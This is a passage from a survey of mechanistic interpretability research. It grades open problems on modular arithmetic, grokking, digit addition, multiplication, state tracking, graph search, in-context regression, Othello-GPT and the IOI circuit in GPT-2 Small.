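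*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with many of the same authors, examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons of a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Both networks had the flat disc of midpoints that was supposed to identify a Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable by this measure. The authors concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

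That conclusion is too strong if "Clock" means the pattern in the outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance-irrelevance values between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network in its modular addition experiments, which is more Clock-like than the original Clock network. These networks have separate input weights for the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested such networks and found that the first layer keeps both angles instead of collapsing them to a midpoint, so the output hardly depends on a − b. The two results are compatible, but they show that whether a network counts as a Clock depends on which part of it one examines.

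*Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in the logits of an artificial Pizza, and vice versa. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence against the other.

The dispute over modular addition is settled at the level of the general method. Networks represent the inputs as waves at particular frequencies, and the right answer is the one consistent with every frequency. Different architectures combine the waves differently, and whether the variants count as one algorithm or two depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. The general description covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it omits the operations that distinguish them, so it cannot replace either explanation of a particular network.

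The case of permutations is less settled. McCracken and colleagues did not train networks on permutations but relied on Stander and colleagues' work on cosets, and they only conjectured about groups between the two extremes. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross published a separate attempt in 2024 to unify and verify the accounts of group operations.

### The four items about modular arithmetic

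**Item 3.3 is solved.** The task was to explain how an MLP with one hidden layer adds modulo a prime. In the networks of He and colleagues, each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave with some frequency and starting angle φ, and its output weights form a wave of the same frequency with starting angle 2φ. Each neuron raises the right answer's score but also adds noise that depends on φ. With many neurons and evenly spread angles, most of the noise cancels.

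The logits have an exact formula in an idealised network whose neurons square their inputs. Up to scale, the logit for candidate c is −1, plus p/2 if c equals a + b, plus p/4 if c equals 2a, plus another p/4 if c equals 2b, with all equalities modulo p. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the logit is 2.5 for the correct answer, 2, then 0.75 for the false peaks at 5 and 6, and −1 for every other candidate.

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and according to this explanation the x/2 parts cancel across neurons, so only the symmetric part |x|/2 should matter. He and colleagues tested this by swapping the ReLUs in a trained network for other functions. As predicted, accuracy stayed at 100% with the symmetric functions |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with x and x³, which have no symmetric part. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with wave-shaped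 weights of this general form and random starting angles gets the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the network widens.

**Item 3.4, on a one-layer transformer that subtracts, is partly solved.** The algebra is easy because reversing b's angle leaves its cosine unchanged and flips the sign of its sine. But the transformer uses the same embedding in both positions, so with uniform attention the equals sign would receive the same sum for 7 − 3 as for 3 − 7. The Pizza algorithm therefore can't carry over unchanged, and an explanation has to show how the network distinguishes the two positions. The student project in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* supports only a partial verdict.

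**Item 3.11 is partly solved.** The question is whether a network trained on several known tasks, such as modular addition and subtraction, learns the same circuits as networks trained on each task alone. The spreadsheet links to a 2024 paper by Hiroki Furuta and co-workers on transformers that grok modular polynomials. The paper includes training on mixtures of tasks, but a full answer would also require identifying which circuits the tasks share and whether those circuits are in superposition.

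**Item 3.23 is partly solved.** Nanda wanted to know whether replacing ReLU with GELU changes the analysis. The spreadsheet lists no work on this, and He and colleagues did not include GELU among the functions they swapped in. Under their explanation, the same waves should work with GELU, because it is also x/2 plus a symmetric function. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) offers some support. It describes an image generator with GELU layers that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum, and the expected products of sines and cosines appear inside it. However, that network is very different from Nanda's, and comparing ReLU and GELU directly in his network would be a small project.

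### Predicting grokking and the choice of frequencies

**Item 5.4**, predicting when grokking will happen, is partly solved. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not make this prediction. Their restricted and excluded losses require the key frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers still usually derive a measure from the final mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

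Researchers have become better at predicting whether a network will grok. According to the review, Vikrant Varma and co-workers treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they predicted, and then observed, two new effects: "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises only partly. Ziming Liu and co-workers could cause or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights.

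He and colleagues also tracked how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency, which can be measured without knowing the final frequencies. But researchers still have to know to look for waves, and no value of the measure indicates the step at which test accuracy will jump.

**Item 5.5**, on why a network ends up with particular frequencies and sometimes switches between them during training, is also partly solved. Random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network with small initial weights, the frequencies within each neuron grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and if its output angle ψ is closer to twice its input angle φ, since the growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ). An early advantage compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. The data can also favour some frequencies.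 In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network received numbers encoded as a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and it learned the strongest first.

Neither result explains why the transformer used five frequencies out of 56. The neurons in He and colleagues' network collectively cover all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes a network use a few frequencies instead of all of them, but they wrote that they did not know why. Switching frequencies in mid-training also remains unexplained.

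The work on frequencies bears on **item 3.28**, "Explore the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis". The hypothesis says that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose lucky initial weights would let it learn the task alone. Like "Explore Deep Double Descent", the item is too open-ended for a verdict. Nanda's underlying question was whether a small algorithmic model could shed light on the hypothesis, and a modular addition model now has. Zhong and colleagues had conjectured that the circles in a Pizza begin as winning tickets, and He and colleagues showed how initial weights determine which frequency wins within a neuron. He and colleagues did not cut out a winning subnetwork and train it alone, which is the test that gave the hypothesis its name.

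### Circuits that form in language models

The remaining items are about circuits in language models. Their numbers come from *Analysing Training Dynamics*, the Coda tracker's page for category 5. From 5.18 onwards, the numbers are one higher than in Nanda's post because the tracker splits one of his problems in two.

By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had found that induction heads form abruptly during training, as a visible bump appears in the loss curve. Items 5.9 to 5.14 are mostly about why this happens. The most relevant later work is a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and co-workers, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained small transformers on artificial data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training to test what the rest of the circuit could learn without waiting for the part they had fixed. They identified three interacting subcircuits whose combined development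 produces the sudden change.

| Item | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | Do the initial weights determine where induction heads form, and can changing them disrupt the process? | Unanswered |
| 5.10 | Why do two particular heads always become induction heads in Nanda's toy models? | Unanswered |
| 5.11 | If one deletes a circuit's future parameters at the start, how much does this delay generalisation? | Unanswered |
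| 5.12 | Can a measure of progress predict when the two heads in the circuit will start working together? | Partly solved: the subcircuits give researchers something to measure |
| 5.13 | Can one predict at the start which heads will pair up first? | Unanswered |
| 5.14 | Does the pairing develop suddenly? | Partly solved, in small models on artificial data |
| 5.22 | Does the abrupt change appear in other public models with saved checkpoints? | Partly solved: researchers have seen it in several families of models, but the item covers a whole library of them |

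For item 5.11, the work on frequencies suggests a guess about modular addition. Deleting a neuron's winning frequency at the start of training should cause the runner-up to replace it, after a delay that depends on how far behind the runner-up was.

Items 5.26 to 5.28, which are partly solved, concern whether the ability to do the IOI task appears suddenly during training and how the heads responsible for it develop. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for IOI and other tasks through the training of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of head responsible for them, after training on similar amounts of text. Individual heads sometimes took over one another's roles later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The study doesn't explain why these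 developments happened when they did.

**Item 5.32** is a hypothesis about scaling laws, the smooth curves along which a language model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Nanda suggested that these curves might be the average of many small, sudden improvements. In 2023, Eric Michaud and co-workers developed a mathematical version called the quantization model. Zhong and colleagues cite it for the idea that a network discovers circuits in discrete steps. Suppose a network learns separate skills in order of usefulness, and the share of text that requires the nth skill is proportional to 1/n^(α+1). After the network has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the losses from the skills it still lacks, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If α is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the remaining loss. The total loss therefore follows a smooth curve even though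 the network learns each skill suddenly.

Michaud and co-workers confirmed this on artificial tasks built from separate skills. For real language models, they had to infer the skills by grouping similar predictions, and they described the match with the observed curve as tentative. The item is partly solved. In their model, many small jumps are enough to produce a scaling law, but gradual improvement in most skills would also produce a smooth curve. To tell these apart, researchers would have to identify a large sample of circuits in one language model and measure when each one formed.

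## Sorting, digit arithmetic, automata and Othello

A compact formula describes how a network does modular addition, whereas most of Nanda's other algorithmic problems have familiar step-by-step solutions, such as adding two numbers from right to left and carrying. A small transformer often can't follow the usual procedure because it has a fixed number of layers and writes its answer from left to right, so researchers have had to find out what it does instead.

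### Sorting lists

Item 3.1 is to explain how a transformer sorts a list of fixed length, such as 4 6 2 9. The model writes one number at a time, so after writing 4, it has to find the smallest remaining number that is at least 4. A single attention head can do most of this by attending to numbers slightly above the last one written and copying what it finds. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* links this item to a code repository called "one-attention-head-is-all-you-need".

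In 2025 Einar Urdshals and Jasmina Urdshals studied one-layer, attention-only transformers that sort with several heads. In some models the heads divided the range of numbers between them. In others, some heads worked against copying. The item is partly solved, because this work describes what the heads do but relies heavily on reading their weights and attention patterns. For lists of varying length (3.2), the spreadsheet lists a volunteer's contact details but no results.

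### Carrying in five-digit addition

The difficult part of item 3.8, five-digit addition or subtraction, is the carry. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. One of their examples is 54321 + 77779 = 132100:

| Column | Digits | Sum of the two digits | Carry from the right | Answer digit |
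|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | 5 + 7 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4 + 7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 1 + 9 | 10 | – | 0 |

The leading 1 of the answer is the carry out of the ten-thousands column. To get the hundreds digit, the model has to compute whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so that column carries only if the units column does, and the model also needs the units digits.

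For each middle digit of the answer, the three heads read three neighbouring columns. One head supplies the last digit of the sum in the digit's own column. Another determines whether the next column to the right makes a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. The third determines whether the column two to the right makes a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe the MLP memorises the right digit for each, though they didn't test this. When they replaced the output of the head for the digit's own column with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

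This algorithm should fail on 445 + 555 = 1000. The thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns that each sum to 9, so the model would have to read four columns. The model does have a high loss on such sums, which supports the explanation. But Quirke and Barez did not work out how the model computes the first two digits of its answer, so the spreadsheet's note that "Transformer addition is now explained" was premature in 2023.

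#### An algorithm that handles long carries

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then studied larger models that get the long carries right. They trained 46 transformers, mostly with two or three layers, and added many difficult sums to the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

The algorithm they found gives each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if its digits sum to 9. The model can then combine columns from left to right, keeping each known value and replacing each U with the value of the next column. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both U, so the carry into the thousands remains uncertain until the model reaches the units, which have the value 1.

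An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 accurate models that do addition, either alone or together with subtraction. Quirke and colleagues then tested the mechanism in more detail on four models. Using activation patching, they changed only the carry that decides a particular answer digit, and that digit changed as predicted. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 components that are useful according to the explanation and replaced the other 104 with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components instead.

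*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) independently gives a broadly similar account. In two-layer models with bidirectional attention, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it.

Item 3.8 is solved for addition but less completely for subtraction, because few models trained on subtraction alone became accurate. In the six-digit model that does both, keeping only the components first identified as useful preserved about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The search had missed several attention heads that do the same job, because deleting any one of them had little effect. Restoring about ten such components brought accuracy back to at least 94%. It is still unknown where the model computes the borrow before these heads deliver it.

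These mixed models also add evidence on item 3.11, about networks trained on several tasks. One model started with 48 components from an addition model, and after training it used 40 of them for subtraction too. This is a clear case of shared circuits, but the item remains partly solved because a proper comparison requires more accurate subtraction-only models.

### Why each digit improves separately

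Item 5.1 is to explain why a model learning five-digit addition improves in a separate jump for each digit, and item 5.2 is to explain the order of the jumps.

Quirke and Barez's one-layer model calculates each digit almost independently. When they deleted the attention output at one position, usually only one answer digit went wrong, and deleting it at the next position affected the next digit. Because the calculations are nearly separate, the model can improve on one digit while remaining poor at the others.

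The arithmetic explains part of the order in which the model learns. The first answer digit is always 0 or 1, and the model learns it much faster than the others. The units digit never receives a carry, so its loss also drops very low early. Within each middle digit, the model improves on sums without a carry before sums with one, because it has to add the column correctly before adding a carry can help.

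But the ten-thousands digit improves faster than the other digits that need carries, and Quirke and Barez could not fully explain this. They suspected the model uses extra attention for this digit at the equals sign. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also plots the loss for each digit and divides addition into similar sub-tasks. Separate circuits explain why the digits improve at different times, but not why each improves suddenly. Both items are partly solved.

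### Multiplication

Item 3.15 is to interpret a model that multiplies five-digit or binary numbers, and even training one is difficult. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but less than 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

The two-layer model reached 100% with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The researchers included the intermediate steps of each multiplication in the training examples, then removed a few more steps each epoch until only the question and answer remained.

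Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then the total for column k is

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, column 3 is the sum of four products and a carry that depends on six more.

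In the successful model, each first-layer head reads a pair of digits and stores information about it at a position in the text. For example, at the position of b₂, one head reads a₁ and b₁ while another reads a₀ and b₂, and both pairs contribute to column 2. Second-layer heads then collect the relevant information from these positions. The model represents digits with waves that repeat every ten, five and two numbers, much as networks do for modular addition.

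The model without this special training learned columns 0 and 1 and the last column, then column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. Bai and colleagues suspected that it couldn't discover by itself which distant digits to combine. To test this, they trained a new model to predict the column total ĉₖ as well as the answer, without giving it any other intermediate steps, and it reached 99% accuracy. The order in which it learned the digits is also relevant to item 5.2, because it started at both ends and worked inwards, and the middle columns have the most products.

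*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the need to combine distant digits comes from how the calculation is laid out, since each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry. This is a good objection to the claim that multiplication is inherently hard for a neural network. It is a weaker objection to Bai and colleagues' explanation of why their model failed, because that model had to produce each digit without writing down intermediate results.

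The item is partly solved. Results from adding the extra training target are strong evidence about why learning fails, but the evidence for how the successful model multiplies comes mainly from attention patterns, changing digits in the input, and probes (small classifiers or regressions trained to read information from activations). A full solution would also need to show that disrupting the proposed paths between layers causes the predicted errors.

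### Automata and shuffled objects

Item 3.12 is about whether models trained on automata match the theory. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) had models track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. This task is a useful test case because a five-object version of it can simulate any finite automaton.

A program would normally apply the shuffles one by one, but a transformer doing this would need about one layer for each shuffle. It can save layers by combining neighbouring shuffles first, since

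a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

One layer can combine shuffles into pairs, the next can combine those pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles because 2⁷ is 128. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

Researchers tested for the associative algorithm by changing the first shuffle in a sequence, then restoring the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. Under this algorithm, information about the first shuffle moves twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so the stretch they need to restore to recover the original answer should grow exponentially with depth. This happened in some models.

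Other models combined this algorithm with a shortcut. Every shuffle is either even or odd, and a model that tracks which kind the combined shuffle is can rule out half of the possible final orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. These models had early attention heads that focused on the odd shuffles, and researchers could read from intermediate layers whether the combined shuffle was even or odd. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Models without the shortcut tended to work better on longer sequences.

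The results partly match theory. Theorists had already used the associative algorithm to prove that a transformer can track such changes with relatively few layers. For three objects, a method that needs the same number of layers for any sequence length is also theoretically possible, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that their models used it. They caution that their tests can rule algorithms out but cannot establish that a model uses exactly the proposed one. They also left open how the models with the shortcut combine the remaining information.

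*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, which correspond roughly to setting a variable once, replacing its value, updating it from its old value, and swapping variables. In theory, a transformer can solve the first level for sequences of any length, but the transformers trained for the study failed on longer sequences even at that level. Proofs about what a transformer can compute are therefore a poor guide to what training will produce. Item 3.12 is partly solved.

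### Finding a path through a tree

The spreadsheet's entry for item 3.12 is about finding paths in trees, so it is more relevant to item 3.10, on graph problems. The entry for 3.10, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024), proves how many layers transformers need for various graph problems, but it does not explain how a trained model works.

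Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did interpret one in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The model receives a list of edges, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It found the complete path in 99.7% of new trees.

Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9. Starting from 1, the model would have to choose between branches without knowing where they lead. Every node has only one parent, however, so it is easier to start at 9 and work back to 7, then 4, then 1. The model does this in three stages:

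1. The first layer copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child.
2. It also copies the goal to the position where the model must predict the next node.
3. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge in which the current node is the child and retrieves its parent.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They resemble induction heads, but they retrieve the token before an earlier match instead of the one after it. A six-layer model uses one layer for preparation, so it can go back five edges.

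The researchers tested this by causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct. For example, if a head only retrieves the node three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on another tree that has the same node there. These swaps preserved almost all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

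On longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes, stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, and joins them. If this isn't enough, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own. As expected, overwriting the stored paths damaged predictions only on long paths, but Brinkmann and colleagues found that other factors also affected those predictions. They analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

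Models trained on different graph problems learn different algorithms. According to *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), models trained to search graphs keep a set of reachable nodes for every node at once, and merge these sets from layer to layer. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model that finds shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. They found that it places edges in a space where distance roughly reflects how far apart they are in the graph, then chooses edges close to the target, with no sign of backward search. When the researchers wrote this method as an ordinary program, it solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the model.

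These models also have to do much of the search before writing their next token. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn to trace the path back to the root and reverse it if it can write out its steps. Item 3.10 is partly solved, and the best evidence is for short paths in trees.

### Learning a linear rule from examples

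Item 3.13 concerns a transformer that reads pairs of numbers or vectors (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ...) and then predicts y for a new x. A linear rule connects each x to its y, but the rule changes from prompt to prompt. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer can predict y about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which appeared in the same month as Nanda's list, Johannes von Oswald and co-workers proposed that a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent on a much smaller model while reading the prompt. Gradient descent is the usual method for training a neural network, and it works by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

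Take a rule of the form y = w·x, start with w = 0, and make one adjustment of size η to reduce half the mean squared error on n examples. The prediction for a new input x is then

(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention head can calculate this sum without the softmax, the function that normally makes attention weights positive and add up to one. The head multiplies each yᵢ by xᵢ·x, the similarity between that example's input and the new input, and adds up the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for y = 2x. One step rarely gives the exact answer, but more layers can take more steps.

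Von Oswald and co-workers trained a single layer of this kind and found that its predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. When they averaged its weights with weights they had constructed by hand, the resulting model still worked. This is strong evidence that the simplified layer implements gradient descent.

The claim is weaker for ordinary transformers. Deqing Fu and co-workers argued in 2023 that predictions improve too quickly from layer to layer for gradient descent, and that the improvement is closer to that of Newton's method. If gradient descent halves the error at each step, an error of 0.5 falls to 0.0625 after three steps. Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step, so the same error falls to about 0.004. Lingfeng Shen and co-workers also objected that reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answers of language models trained on ordinary text,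 but doesn't change the sum above.

Item 3.13 is partly solved. Researchers have explained the simplified layer, but for full transformers they have mostly compared outputs with those of known methods. This doesn't establish which method a transformer uses, because several can give similar outputs. Item 3.14, which covers more complicated rules such as decision trees and small neural networks, is unanswered. Garg and co-workers showed that transformers can learn these rules from examples, but not how they do it, and the spreadsheet lists no work on the item.

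### Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of random legal moves. The lists did not include the state of the board, yet almost all of the model's predicted moves were legal.

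They trained probes to determine from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look only for directions in the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7%. When the researchers used the probes with a hidden layer to change the board represented in the activations, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the new board. The model seemed to represent the board, but not as simple directions.

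Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that the model does use directions, but they represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. If a direction has the value +1 for mine and −1 for yours, a disc that stays black has the value +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so a linear probe can't use this direction alone to identify black discs on every turn. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were over 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding or subtracting these directions changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complex method.

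This answers Nanda's question about what the original probes had found. The other part of item 3.20, the algorithm that computes the board, is still only partly understood. To update the board, the model must determine which discs each move flipped, in up to eight directions, and each flip can affect later ones. A 2024 post by jylin04 and three co-authors, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many neurons that follow simple rules about a few nearby squares. One neuron might respond when someone has just played on a particular square and certain discs lie next to it. Together, many such rules can give a nearly correct board without any general procedure for flipping a line of discs.

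The same evidence partly solves items 3.31 and 3.32. Item 3.31 is to find separate circuits for computing the board and for using it to choose a move, and item 3.32 is to understand the model's neurons. The board directions make both much easier, because researchers can use them to check which squares affect a neuron's input. Researchers still lack a full list of the rules, an account of how the model resolves conflicts between them, and a circuit that connects the board to the legal moves. Items 3.30 and 3.33 are invitations to choose an Othello project or test other ideas, so neither can receive a verdict.

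### How many algorithmic items were solved?

Item 3.16 is to train a model on repeated sequences and reverse-engineer its induction heads. Experiments by Aaditya Singh and co-workers on how these heads form are enough to solve it, although they used sequences of examples and labels instead of random tokens.

Item 3.27 is to find a case where direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds to a logit, is highly misleading. In 2023 James Dao and co-workers found one in a four-layer language model. Later heads erased information that an earlier head had written, but the calculation still showed the earlier head having a large effect on the answer. This one clear example is enough to solve the item.

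Item 3.21 is to explain how a head finds the previous token with rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position. A head can offset this rotation so that its attention score is highest at a distance of one token. If each position adds one radian, the score at distance d is cos(d − 1), which is 1 for the previous token but also 0.96 for the token seven places back. The head needs additional rotation speeds to distinguish the two. In 2024, Federico Barbero and co-workers described previous-token heads in the language model Gemma 7B that work in this general way. The item is only partly solved, because it calls for a one-layer model trained solely on this task.

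The table below includes the verdicts on modular arithmetic and on finding the largest number in a list. It leaves out five open-ended items (3.17, 3.28, 3.29, 3.30 and 3.33) and four on memorisation and indirect object identification (3.18, 3.19, 3.22 and 3.24), which depend on work outside this category.

| Verdict | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 5 | 3.3, 3.5, 3.8, 3.16, 3.27 |
| Partly solved | 12 | 3.1, 3.4, 3.10–3.13, 3.15, 3.20, 3.21, 3.23, 3.31, 3.32 |
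| Superseded | 0 | – |
| Unanswered | 7 | 3.2, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 3.14, 3.25, 3.26 |

Only five of the 24 algorithmic problems have an answer that passes the test for a solution, though researchers have at least a partial explanation for 17. Counting graph problems as solved because of the results on short paths in trees would raise the number solved to six.

The verdicts of "unanswered" are less certain than the others because some rest mainly on the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet links to a volunteer's document on permuting lists (3.6) and to code for predicting the output of a simple program (3.9), but neither entry links to a published explanation that someone has tested. It has nothing on comparing ways to simplify a network's weights and activations (3.25 and 3.26) or on Fibonacci-style sequences (3.7).

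Difficulty does not explain all of these gaps, since Nanda gave items 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7 his easiest rating. In item 3.7, a model has to add the previous two numbers to get the next, which is modular addition if the numbers wrap around at some maximum. A newcomer could probably test in a few days whether the known explanation of modular addition carries over.

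## Circuits in real language models and the tools for finding them

The networks in the algorithmic items learn one task each, but most of category 2 is about language models trained on ordinary text, in which a single head may serve many purposes. In 2022 Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in such models and wanted at least 20. Until that year, according to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, researchers had mostly studied particular features or neurons instead of tracing a whole task from input to output.

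### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

Nanda's main example was the IOI circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because its criterion is stricter than comparing the two names.

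One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 attention heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records at "went" that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first one and passes on its position |
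| Induction | Passes on the same position, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Reads this position at the final "to" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

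Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another without changing its other effects. First they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few late heads made much difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back to the input.

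When given a name, a name mover's OV circuit had that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John", as the explanation predicts.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's gap. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model even more closely, so a good score on this test doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

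A harder test is to delete the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compare the two. They behaved alike after random deletions and after the deletion of any whole type of head. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found deletions that made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original lead. They couldn't interpret these sets of heads. They also didn't explain the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. By the standard used for the items, the best-known circuit in a language model is only partly solved.

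### The heads that lower the right answer

Item 2.23 is the question of what the name movers, especially the negative ones, do outside IOI. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) answered this for L10H7, one of the two negative heads, by studying it on ordinary web text.

Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small predict another "love". L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the word that L10H7 suppresses is the right answer, so the same behaviour looks like a mistake.

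The head's weights fit this explanation. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. They calculated that figure by comparing how far the model's predictions moved from the originals with how far they moved when the head's direct effect was deleted.

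Item 2.23 also includes finding cases in which negative heads help, and the web text contains many. Researchers best understand the role of L10H7 across the whole training distribution, and have studied the regular and backup name movers less thoroughly. However, Jack Merullo and co-workers found in 2023 that GPT-2 Medium uses much of its IOI circuit to answer questions about the colours of objects, with about 78% of the heads overlapping. The item is partly solved.

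### Why deleting a head can do so little damage

When Wang and colleagues deleted all three name mover heads, the correct name's lead shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Items 2.19, 2.20 and 2.24 concern this effect, which researchers now call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it.

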